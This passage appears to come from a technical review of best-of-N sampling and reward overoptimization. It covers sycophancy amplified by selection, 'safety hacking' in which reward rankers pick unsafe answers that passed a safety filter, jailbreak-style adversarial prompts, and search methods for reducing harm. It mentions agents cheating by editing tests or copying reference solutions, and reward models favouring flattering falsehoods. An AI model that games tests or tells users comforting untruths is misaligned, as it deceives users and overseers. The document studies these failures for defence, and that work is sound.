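where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. As long as K is the smaller of the two terms, more search can help. Once K is larger, the training data set the limit, and extra search brings the risk of overoptimization without raising the ceiling. If p were 0.1%, for example, 300,000 comparisons would support about 6.4 nats, or roughly 1,600 candidates. Nobody knows p for a real model, so the formula is better at showing how the limit grows than at setting N.

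The experiment used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the N with the highest true reward and compared these peaks across training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peaks rose almost exactly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results nearly as well, but a straight line fitted badly, so the returns to data diminish fast. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 11%. The pattern held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. A developer who wants to search much harder without overoptimizing will therefore gain little from collecting more of the same preference data.

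Overoptimization also occurs outside chat. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested models that control robots, using a verifier that scored both safety and progress on the task. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

Overoptimization doesn't appear in every experiment. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a selector model, choosing among several possible actions at each turn of a task, would favour shortcuts such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. A judge checked all 2,300 attempts that passed and flagged 17 for cheating, with no significant difference between best-of-N and the baseline. Cheating was rare to begin with, so the selector had few cheats to choose from. With at most three flagged attempts in any setting, the experiment could also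 have missed a doubling of the rate.

### When the average improves and errors multiply

A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can rank answers, but its scores don't show whether the best one is good enough. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a reward model using a simulated labeller that could reject both answers in a pair, so the model learned to score acceptable answers above zero and unacceptable ones below it. In their small-scale task, a 270-million-parameter model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, from −1 to 1.

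As N rose from 1 to 32, average true reward improved, but false acceptances rose from 104 to 210. A false acceptance is a selected answer that the reward model scores above zero although its true reward is below zero. The paper reports a test set of 1,000 prompts, but its counts for N = 32 add up to 2,000, so the false acceptance rate at N = 32 may be about 10% rather than 21%.

The average and the number of errors can rise together because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. On the easy prompts, a single answer is acceptable 80% of the time, and the best of 32 is acceptable 99% of the time. On the hard prompts, the model never writes an acceptable answer. The reward model wrongly approves 5% of bad answers, and true reward is 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one. With 32 bad answers in the pool for a hard prompt, the chance that at least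 one gets approved is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, and best-of-N will return an approved answer if there is one. If the reward model also approves the few bad answers that win on easy prompts, the totals are:

| | Average true reward | Bad answers returned | Bad answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.44 | 280 | 14 |
| N = 32 | 0.78 | 109 | 90 |

The system returns far fewer bad answers at N = 32, so the doubling in Rho and Lee's experiment doesn't show that users got more of them. But the reward model approves most of the bad answers that remain. Best-of-32 returned 387 unacceptable answers, and the reward model correctly rated only 177 of them below zero. False acceptances matter most when a product uses the score to decide whether to show an answer or pass the question to a person. A cut-off that works for single answers is too lenient for the best of 32.

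Rho and Lee therefore raise the cut-off as N grows. They collect scores from hard prompts and choose the cut-off τ so that

F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(s) is the share of those scores at or below s. If 90% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, a single answer has a 10% chance of approval. To keep the chance at 10% for the best of 32, the cut-off has to admit only the top 0.33% of answers. In the experiment, the system drew 16 candidates, stopped if one passed, and otherwise drew 16 more. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, but the number of acceptable answers that it wrongly rejected rose from 74 to 548. That trade might make sense for medical advice, where a person can take over, but probably not for a general chatbot.

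### Sycophancy under best-of-N

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken belief. It can be dangerous if the belief is about a medicine, and human raters may reward it because agreement is pleasant. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how selection changes sycophancy. They sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and scored them with the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

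As N grew, the answers selected by the preference model followed users' wrong suggestions less often and were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But sycophancy stayed higher than when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the preference model scored.

In a second, harder test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, instructed the model to agree with them, and searched 4,096 answers for each. On the hardest misconceptions, best-of-N with the Claude 2 preference model still returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because in those cases the pool contained no truthful answer. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model scored a sycophantic answer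 above a truthful one that was available.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when selection raises sycophancy and when it lowers it. For any behaviour g, with g = 1 if an answer shows it and 0 otherwise, best-of-N changes its rate by exactly

N × Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

Here U is the answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, and the covariance is taken over the base policy. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N U^(N−1). At N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Sycophancy therefore increases if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. The theorem also applies to harmful content and any other behaviour that a judge can label.

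To find out how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced a warmer style that reward models score more highly, which could have affected the comparison.

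The researchers then ran best-of-N with a different base policy. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher than correction, and fell on the others. This may explain the mixed results in the earlier study. If correction scores higher on most prompts, average sycophancy can fall as N grows while users with certain misconceptions get more agreement.

### Lower true reward and unsafe answers

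True reward in these experiments usually combines many qualities in a single number, so a fall in the average doesn't show whether answers have become less safe. Suppose the average drops by 0.1 between N = 100 and N = 1,000. Every answer may have become slightly too long, lowering each score by 0.1 with no change in safety. The same drop would occur if most answers were as good as before but dangerous answers, which score 5 points lower, had risen from 1% to 3% of the total.

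A rising average can also hide harm, depending on the gold model. The one Gao and colleagues used was trained on human preferences, so its "true" reward could penalize refusals. They name the gap between what labellers choose and what people want as the main limitation of their work, because their design cannot measure it.

Limiting the KL divergence doesn't solve this either. If selection raised the unsafe rate from 0.01% to 1% and changed nothing else, the KL divergence would be only 0.036 nats, a hundredth of the formula's value for best-of-100. To find out how search affects safety, a developer has to measure the unsafe rate among selected answers at each N, and report results separately for prompts where unsafe answers score higher than safe ones.

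## What happens when a safety filter is combined with a reward ranker?

A safety filter can keep a reward model from picking unsafe answers by removing them before the ranking starts. The system draws N candidates, and a safety model gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The system discards every candidate that scores below a threshold, and the reward model ranks the rest. The user gets the remaining candidate with the highest reward, or no answer if none remain.

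The filter, like the reward model, is a trained model and lets some unsafe answers through, so the safety of the final answer also depends on which answers the reward model prefers. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto study what happens to those unsafe answers as N grows. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an answer that passes the learned filter but is unsafe. They separate two causes: contamination, the presence of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter, and amplification, the reward model's tendency to rank those unsafe answers above the safe ones.

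The share of accepted answers that are unsafe depends on the prompt as well as the filter. Suppose a filter accepts 95% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones. If 1% of the candidates for a prompt are unsafe, about 0.05% of the accepted answers are unsafe. If 90% of the candidates are unsafe, that share rises to 32%. A system that returned a random accepted answer would have these unsafe rates among the answers it returned, however many candidates it drew. Ranking by reward can raise or lower these rates.

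### Safe and unsafe survivors compete for the top score

The outcome depends on a contest between two best scores, as in the analysis by Yano and colleagues, except that only answers that pass the filter take part. Wachi and colleagues derive limits on the result that hold for any N and any shape of score distribution. Let A(t) be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and gets a reward above t. Let B(t) be the same chance for an unsafe draw. Then, for any t,

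(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N ≤ chance of safety hacking ≤ 1 − (1 − B)^N + (1 − A − B)^N

The left side is the chance that at least one unsafe survivor scores above t and no safe survivor does, in which case an unsafe answer must win. The right side is one minus the chance that at least one safe survivor scores above t and no unsafe survivor does. A safe answer must win in that case, so the chance of safety hacking is at most the right side.

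Suppose one draw in 1,000 is an unsafe output that passes the filter with a reward above t, and one in 10,000 is a safe output that passes with a reward above t. With 1,000 draws, the chance of safety hacking is between 57% and 96%. Trying other values of t separately for the lower and upper bounds can narrow the range.

The limits also show that the chance of safety hacking approaches 1 if t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe survivors above t shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows indefinitely. This can happen when the reward model's errors follow bell curves with a wider spread for unsafe survivors than for safe ones, even if the safe ones have a higher true reward.

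### Why a tiny average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a filter by its average error over ordinary answers, but best-of-N returns an extreme answer. Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a language model that has only two possible answers to a prompt. Suppose the unsafe answer appears once in 10,000 draws. The filter wrongly scores it 0.8, just enough to pass, and the reward model scores it 0.1 too high. The filter and the reward model both score the safe answer correctly. The root-mean-square error is therefore only 0.008 for the filter and 0.001 for the reward model.

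The two answers should get the same reward, so the error of 0.1 is enough to make the unsafe one win whenever it is in the pool. With 30,000 candidates, that happens 95% of the time. In general, if unsafe survivors make up a share ε of all draws and always win, a system needs about 3/ε candidates to have a 95% chance of choosing one. A filter that lets through a tenth as many unsafe answers therefore raises the number of candidates needed tenfold, but doesn't remove the failure. That may still be enough for a developer, since with 100 candidates the chance of safety hacking in this example is only 1%.

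Safety hacking also rose in the paper's toy simulation, from 2.3% of returned answers at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. Each candidate has a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of failing. Among candidates that pass, the true reward is 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The reward model adds random errors to these values, with a spread of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

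As the ranker came to select mostly unsafe answers, the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. In a pool of 8,192, about 3,200 safe answers and only about 82 unsafe ones pass the filter, but the ranker usually picks an unsafe one because the best of them typically scores about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for the best safe answer.

When the researchers picked at random from the outputs that passed the filter, the rate of safety hacking stayed near its starting value. When they gave safe and unsafe outputs the same error spread of 0.2, ranking by reward eliminated safety hacking by N = 32. With a spread of 0.6 for unsafe outputs, the rate reached 70% at N = 8,192. A filter that lets some unsafe outputs through is therefore not enough to cause safety hacking, even with a large N. The reward model also has to give some of those outputs very high scores, which the simulation assumes.

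### The test on 714 harmful requests

To find out whether real reward models do this, Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public safety benchmarks, using 179 to set up the methods and 714 to test them. They sampled 256 answers to each request from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of 1.0. An answer passed the filter if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, gave it at least a 95% chance of being safe.

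A reward model called Beaver then ranked the answers that passed the safety filter. A separate classifier, built for the HarmBench safety benchmark, determined which answers counted as unsafe. Pool sizes ranged from 1 to 256, and the results are averages over 100 random orderings of the candidates.

With Beaver as the ranker, the unsafe rate among returned answers rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 9.1% to 6.8% over the same range. Everything else stayed the same, including the candidates, the filter's decisions and the judge's labels.

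An unsafe answer can win in two ways. In unsafe-only exposure, every survivor in the pool is unsafe, so any ranker would return an unsafe answer. In a competitive win, the pool has safe survivors too, but an unsafe one gets the highest reward. The results split as follows, with small differences due to rounding:

| | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-only exposure | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
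| Competitive wins | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total unsafe rate | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With a single candidate, the reward model has nothing to rank, so the whole 9.1% is unsafe-only exposure. Drawing more candidates nearly eliminates this exposure, because almost every pool eventually contains a safe survivor. Ranking doesn't affect it, so it is the same for both reward models. The gap between 13.4% and 6.8% must therefore come entirely from how the two models rank the same survivors.

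The filter still matters, since an unsafe answer has to pass it before the ranker can choose it. But with these candidates and this filter, a perfect ranker would have reduced the unsafe rate to 1.6%, and even with Skywork the rate was more than four times that.

The pattern was similar when the researchers used ShieldGemma, a Google safety classifier, as the filter and set its threshold to pass about the same share of answers. With Beaver as the ranker, the unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. The increase is modest relative to the standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, although both rates come from the same requests. Unsafe-only exposure fell to 1.0%, and competitive wins rose to 13.8%.

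When a pool of 256 had both safe and unsafe responses that passed the filter, the ranker chose an unsafe one 35% of the time. About 39% of the answered requests therefore had such mixed pools (13.8% divided by 35%). The share of pools with at least one unsafe response that passed the filter rose from 12% to about 40%, but the unsafe rate among returned answers rose by less than 3 points.

These rates leave out requests that got no answer. With ShieldGemma, 14% of requests went unanswered at N = 1, but only 1% at N = 256. A system that draws more candidates therefore answers more of the harmful requests, and the share of all requests that end in an unsafe answer probably rises by more than the published rates suggest.

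### Why Beaver and Skywork pull in opposite directions

The Beaver reward model comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method for training language models with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Human raters compared pairs of answers independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained the reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a separate cost model. Dai and colleagues show how the two ratings can conflict with a request for advice on becoming a serial killer. A complete, well-organized reply counts as more helpful than a refusal, even though the refusal is safer.

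Beaver's reward model was not meant to judge safety by itself, and it does so badly. *RewardBench* (2024), which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, gives it a safety score of 29.4, compared with 50 for random guessing. Beaver's cost model scores 81.8.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million selected comparisons that cover many kinds of preference. The version used in the filter experiment scores 96.7 for safety on the second edition of RewardBench, a different test from the one used to evaluate Beaver, and 82.8 on another benchmark's best-of-N test for harmlessness.

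A developer could easily build the combination tested here, a safety filter followed by Beaver without its cost model, because it seems natural to rank by helpfulness alone when a filter already handles safety. The experiment shows the weakness of this design, since the unsafe answers that pass the filter may be the ones the helpfulness model scores highest. A developer with a modern general-purpose reward model may well do better than 13.4%. A good safety benchmark score for the ranker is encouraging but proves little about large N, because the benchmark measures typical comparisons and not the highest scores.

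### How far the results reach

All 714 requests were harmful, so the unsafe rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, where contamination should be far lower. All the answers came from one small model that Alibaba released in 2024. A model that refuses more reliably would produce fewer unsafe answers for the filter to miss.

The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. Some apparent cases of safety hacking may be harmless answers that it wrongly flagged, and if it tends to flag detailed answers, it would exaggerate the rise under Beaver. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, provides some support for that rise. It rated answers from 0 (unsafe or useless) to 1 (safe and fully meeting a legitimate request). With Beaver, GPT-5 mini's average rating fell as N grew, while Beaver's own scores rose.

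A robot simulator can check safety without a fallible language-model judge. In the experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, a robot arm worked near obstacles and simulated human hands. The researchers added errors of around 10 cm to the verifier's predicted object positions. In one analysis, they discarded every action that the verifier predicted would break a safety rule, then picked the remaining action with the most predicted progress. Across the same saved situations, unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

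Some of this increase may have occurred because the robot acted more often when it had more candidates. In 268 of the situations, none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the selection rule took no action. With 75 candidates, it always chose an action. The robot's usual selection rule instead added the safety and progress scores together. Under that rule, the share of runs with a violation fell slightly over all 60 tasks and three types of verifier error, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With an accurate verifier it fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the safety benefit of using more candidates.

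The mathematical analysis by Wachi and colleagues covers only independent samples that the system filters once and then ranks, not tree search. They suspect that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify a filter's mistakes more than a single ranking does, but they did not test this.

### Limiting how strongly the ranker selects

Wachi and colleagues also tested a gentler way of choosing among the candidates that passed the safety filter. It builds on *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which introduced a method that sets the number of samples and the strength of selection separately. In ordinary best-of-N, drawing more candidates also makes selection stronger.

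Their version, called constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the filter as before and limits the rewards to a fixed range. It then draws one survivor at random, with probability proportional to

w = max( 0, (reward − λ) / β )

The developer sets β, and the system finds the λ that makes the weights average 1. Suppose three answers pass the safety filter, with rewards of 1, 2 and 6. With β = 4, λ is −1, and the chances of selection are 17%, 25% and 58%. With β = 1, λ is 3, and the system always selects the highest-reward answer, as in best-of-N.

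No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the reward range. In the toy simulation, R was 4 and β was 1, so no survivor could become more than five times as likely as under a random pick. If 100 candidates survive, the top one has at most a 5% chance of selection, however high its reward. This leads to a limit on safety hacking that doesn't depend on N:

chance of safety hacking ≤ κ + √( (R/β) κ (1 − κ) )

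Here κ is the contamination, the share of survivors that are unsafe. In the toy simulation κ was 2.5%, which gives a limit of 34% under the formula. Multiplying κ by the largest possible weight gives a tighter limit of 12.5%. The measured rate was lower than both, staying between 1.5% and 2.4% for every N up to 8,192. At N = 8,192, ordinary selection failed almost every time.

The protection weakens if β is too small. At N = 8,192, the rate of safety hacking was 1.5% with β = 1, 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15% with β = 0.02. β also affects quality, and true reward was highest with β between about 0.5 and 1.

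On the harmful requests, the method kept the unsafe rate closer to that of a random survivor when Beaver did the ranking. With Skywork at N = 256, however, constrained pessimistic sampling returned an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection. Skywork tends to give its highest scores to safe answers, so weakening its influence let more unsafe ones through. The underlying theorem limits how far the unsafe rate can move from κ in either direction, so it restricts improvement as well as harm. A developer who doesn't know whether a ranker favours safe or unsafe answers may accept that limit, but labelled answers from the model could show whether it is necessary.

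### Folding the cost of harm into the reward

A filter treats every answer above its threshold alike. An answer that barely passes competes on equal terms with one that is clearly safe, and the reward model alone decides between them. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead keep the safety score in the ranking. Their method returns the candidate with the highest value of

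r − λc

where r is the reward, c is a cost model's estimate of harm, and λ sets the price of harm. This λ has nothing to do with the one in constrained pessimistic sampling. Suppose that a detailed harmful reply has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3. With λ = 0, the harmful reply wins. With λ = 0.6, it scores 2.6 and the refusal scores 3.8.

The developer sets a limit on the average cost, and λ is calculated from that limit. To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They considered an ideal policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by exp((r − λc)/β), up to a constant, where β controls how far the policy may move from the original model. Its average cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. To be cautious, they repeated the calculation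 on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and used a value near the top of the resulting range.

They then applied the combined score to best-of-20 with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B. Lower costs mean less harm:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No value works | — |

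Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 multiplies the weight on harm by ten, which leaves the reward with little influence on the choice. No ranking can meet a limit of −5 because the model doesn't produce enough answers with low harm scores.

A limit on the average cost still allows individual answers to be harmful. If 90 answers had a cost of −5 and 10 had a cost of 4, the average would be −4.1, which satisfies a limit of −4. A high enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. In the example with λ = 0.6, the harmful reply would rank above the refusal if its reward were 7 instead of 5. A hard filter would discard that reply at any reward, if it detected the harm. Neither method offers much protection when the safety model scores a harmful answer as clearly safe.

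Whether the combined score appears to make answers safer depends on which model judges them. Chittepu and colleagues used two Beaver models to measure helpfulness and harm on 1,024 prompts. They found that the calibrated λ gave the best balance of any method that left the language model unchanged, while best-of-20 with λ = 0 returned very harmful answers. But when GPT-4o mini rated the same answers, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings differed little across λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.

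The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o mini's tendency to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. This explanation is plausible, but the Beaver judges may also make some of the same errors as the cost model that selected the answers, since both come from closely related research on the same kind of preference data. Human ratings would help settle which judge is more accurate.

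The researchers also warn against drawing fewer candidates per prompt than were used in the calibration, because the calculated λ would then be too high. They used 20 for both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same λ still works when a system draws hundreds of candidates, which gives the reward and cost models more chances to make an extreme mistake.

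## Can search reduce harmful answers when the scorer measures safety?

A developer can rank candidate answers by their safety score instead of using a safety filter and then ranking by reward, which can still favour unsafe answers that pass the filter. Under safety ranking, detail or helpfulness doesn't improve an unsafe answer's rank, and the answer is selected only if the scorer wrongly rates it the safest. In tests on harmful requests, searches of this kind have cut the rate of harmful answers by roughly half or more. However, they need far more computation than generating a single answer, and many harmful answers remained when the base policy was very unsafe.

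### Four search methods with equal computation

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, compared search methods on adversarial prompts, which combine a harmful request with an attempt to get past the model's safety training. Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and the small safety classifier Llama Guard 3 1B scored them. Each method got about as much computation as best-of-N uses for 32 candidates. The table gives the share of prompts that ended in a harmful answer on two test sets:

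| Method | Harmful HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Every method helped, but the two standard tree searches, which often beat best-of-N on maths problems, did clearly worse than it here.

The main reason is the amount of compute that scoring takes. Suppose beam search has 4 branches and tries 20 possible next tokens for each. An ordinary process reward model needs a separate call for every continuation, which makes 80 calls per step and 2,560 for a 32-token answer. Best-of-32 needs 32 calls, one for each finished answer. The scorer has an eighth as many parameters as the model that writes the answers, but even if each call processes just one new token, 80 calls take about as much compute as writing 10 tokens. The four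 branches together grow by only 4 tokens in that step.

In a smaller test, Qiu and colleagues had beam search try four continuations at each step instead of two. The harmful rate fell from 78% to 56%, but the search used 2.6 times as much computation. Letting Monte Carlo tree search look two steps further ahead took 8% more computation and lowered the rate from 91% to 88%. These rates are all multiples of 1/32, rounded to the nearest percent, which suggests that the test used 32 prompts and that the second improvement came from a single prompt.

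Another explanation the researchers give is that a search on maths problems can combine branches that reach the same final answer, but safe replies to a harmful request have no fixed final answer to vote on.

### Scoring every next token at once

SAFFRON-1 is a beam search whose scorer rates every possible next token for a branch in one call. In the example above, a step needs 4 calls instead of 80. The search considers only the most likely next tokens, which together hold about 80% of the probability, so that the text stays coherent. It then keeps the continuations with the highest predicted safety. It also stores the calculations for text that several branches share, so it doesn't repeat them.

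To train the scorer, Qiu and colleagues had Llama Guard rate 4 million partial texts from a public set of conversations. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama Guard to predict each rating before the text's last token appeared. The scorer was trained only on tokens that occur in the conversations, so its scores for other tokens would be arbitrary, and the search excludes them. Most predictions were within 1 point of Llama Guard's rating, on a scale from about −10 to 10.

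The saving was large. SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion arithmetic operations to bring the harmful rate down to around 40%, while the best of the other methods needed about 190 trillion. More branches also kept helping on Harmful HEx-PHI:

| Number of branches | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 82.7% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 49.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

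Each doubling of the number of branches cut the rate of harmful answers by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off. With 64 branches, a third of the prompts still ended in a harmful answer.

The paper doesn't name the judge that rated the final answers, so it's unclear how far to trust these figures. SAFFRON-1 imitates Llama Guard, including its mistakes. If Llama Guard or a closely related model also judged the final answers, harmful answers that the scorer wrongly rated as safe would count as safe in the results, and the comparison would favour whichever method searched hardest for high scores. A judge unrelated to Llama Guard would make the results more convincing, but the paper doesn't confirm that the researchers used one.

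The answers were also limited to 32 tokens, or about 25 words. A reply can open with a warning and give the harmful instructions later, like the passport-forging reply in the test by Angell and colleagues. Such a reply might look like a refusal if it were cut off after 25 words. Longer answers would also require more computation. A search that scores every token needs about 16 times as many scoring steps for 500 tokens as for 32, while best-of-N still needs one scoring call per candidate, although each call processes more text.

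### Rewarding answers that are safe and useful

A scorer that measures only safety gives a useful safe answer no advantage over an empty one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, designed a reward that includes both qualities. Each finished answer gets a safety rating S and a helpfulness rating H, both between −1 and 1, and S is positive only if the answer is safe. The reward is

R = S × H + 2S = S (H + 2)

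Since H + 2 is always positive, every safe answer gets a positive reward and every unsafe answer a negative one. With S = 1, the reward runs from 1 for a useless safe answer to 3 for a very helpful one. With S = −1, it runs from −1 to −3, and the most helpful instructions for doing harm get the lowest reward. A plain helpfulness model such as Beaver's does the opposite, giving harmful instructions a higher reward the more helpful they are.

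The researchers used this reward in a Monte Carlo tree search to produce training data. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on nearly 20,000 examples in which GPT-4o reasoned through a request step by step before answering it. The model then tried different reasoning steps for each prompt, for up to 200 search rounds, and rated its own final answers. The researchers used pairs of better and worse steps from the resulting trees for the next round of training. After three rounds of training, the model's safety score on adversarial StrongREJECT prompts had risen from 0.41 to 0.88, out of a possible 1.

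A safe finished answer always scores higher than an unsafe one, but this ordering doesn't hold for branches, because tree search averages the rewards that follow from a branch. Suppose one branch leads to a very helpful safe answer (reward 3) 90% of the time and to very helpful harmful instructions (reward −3) 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. A branch that always ends in a useless refusal averages 1, so the search ranks the risky branch higher.

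Zhang and colleagues used the same trees to train a process reward model. Each partial answer in a tree already had an estimated value, based on the final answers that followed from it. The researchers paired partial answers of equal depth, added some pairs of complete answers, and trained the model on about 70,000 pairs to score the better answer in each pair higher.

They then used this scorer for search at test time. Best-of-N and beam search each raised the safety score by about 0.06. Beam search raised it from 0.880 to 0.939, slightly above the 0.936 they measured for Claude 3.5, a much larger commercial model. Most of the total improvement came from training, but search halved the remaining gap to a perfect score. Search also raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a general helpfulness test by more than 3 percentage points.

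Beam search performed about as well as best-of-N here, unlike in the SAFFRON-1 comparison. One likely reason is that each step was a whole block of reasoning rather than a single token, so the search called the scorer far less often. Another is that the researchers counted only the steps the model generated and left out the compute used to score them.

GPT-4o judged the StrongREJECT answers, but a different scorer guided the search, so an answer that the scorer overrated could still fail the test. However, GPT-4o also wrote the examples for the first stage of training, so the judge was not completely separate from the method.

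### What "almost surely safe" means

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, go further and offer a mathematical guarantee. In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability 1. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a cost whenever a cost model detects harm in the text so far:

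zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Here zₜ is the remaining budget, cₜ is the cost of the newest passage, and γ is a discount factor, which the researchers set to 0.999. Suppose an answer starts with a budget of 10 and its first two passages have costs of 4 and 5, leaving about 1. If the next passage has a cost of 2, the budget runs out and the whole answer gets an infinite penalty, however helpful it is.

If a method of generating text had any chance of exceeding the budget, its expected penalty would be infinite. So if the best possible method has a finite expected penalty, it has zero chance of exceeding the budget.

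This guarantee applies to the cost model's budget, so it protects users only if the cost model detects harm. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, because otherwise a few harmless sentences could offset the cost of harmful ones. The cost model in the experiments can produce negative scores, which would have to be set to zero to meet this assumption.

The guarantee also requires that it be possible to stay within the budget. In principle this is usually easy, since a fixed refusal would do if the cost model scores it as within the budget. The hardest condition is that the search must find the best possible way of generating text. A real search tries a limited number of continuations, uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one, and may rely on a trained critic to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within the budget.

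Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, which does. The search wrote text in blocks of 32 tokens and drew 128 candidate blocks at a time. An answer counted as safe if its total cost stayed within the budget. The best-of-N and beam searches in this table used the same budget rule:

| Method | Alpaca: safe answers | Alpaca: time | Beaver: safe answers | Beaver: time |
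|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 1.1 s | 75.9% | 1.2 s |
| Best-of-200 | 60.1% | 58 s | 97.8% | 58 s |
| Beam search, 128 candidates | 58.9% | 39 s | 97.4% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 s | 100% | 39 s |

These are large improvements, but about one answer in eleven on Alpaca still exceeded the budget, so the practical method does not reach the theorem's probability of 1. The same cost model guided the search, helped train the critic and scored the answers. The 100% for Beaver therefore means that every answer was safe according to the cost model, and a different evaluator might have found some of them harmful.

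The experiment also shows how a strict limit on harm differs from a penalty on harm, the approach that Chittepu and colleagues use. With 500 candidates from Alpaca, best-of-N with a fixed penalty achieved an average harm score of −1.27 (lower is safer), and 52% of its answers stayed within the limit. With the strict limit, the average harm score was higher, at 0.42, but 66% of answers stayed within the limit and the average reward was also higher. The penalty kept lowering the harm scores of answers that were already safe, which reduced their quality, while other answers still exceeded the limit.

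### When nearly every candidate is unsafe

Search can only return answers that the base policy can generate. If 1% of complete answers to a prompt are safe, a search over 32 candidates returns an unsafe answer 72% of the time, even with a perfect safety scorer. If 0.1% are safe, the rate is 97% with 32 candidates and 61% with 500.

Step-by-step search can do better on such prompts. Suppose that a safe answer needs a good first half followed by a good second half, and the model has a 10% chance of writing each. Best-of-32 has a 28% chance of drawing a safe answer. A search that draws 16 first halves, keeps the best one and then draws 16 second halves has a 66% chance and generates half as much text. This calculation assumes that the scorer can recognize a good first half.

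The results for Harmful HEx-PHI suggest that difficult prompts were common or that Llama Guard often missed the safest candidate. If every draw for every prompt had the same 89.7% chance of being harmful, only 3% of pools of 32 would contain no safe answer, but best-of-N returned a harmful answer to 58% of the prompts. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many pools contained a safe answer, a figure that would distinguish the two explanations.

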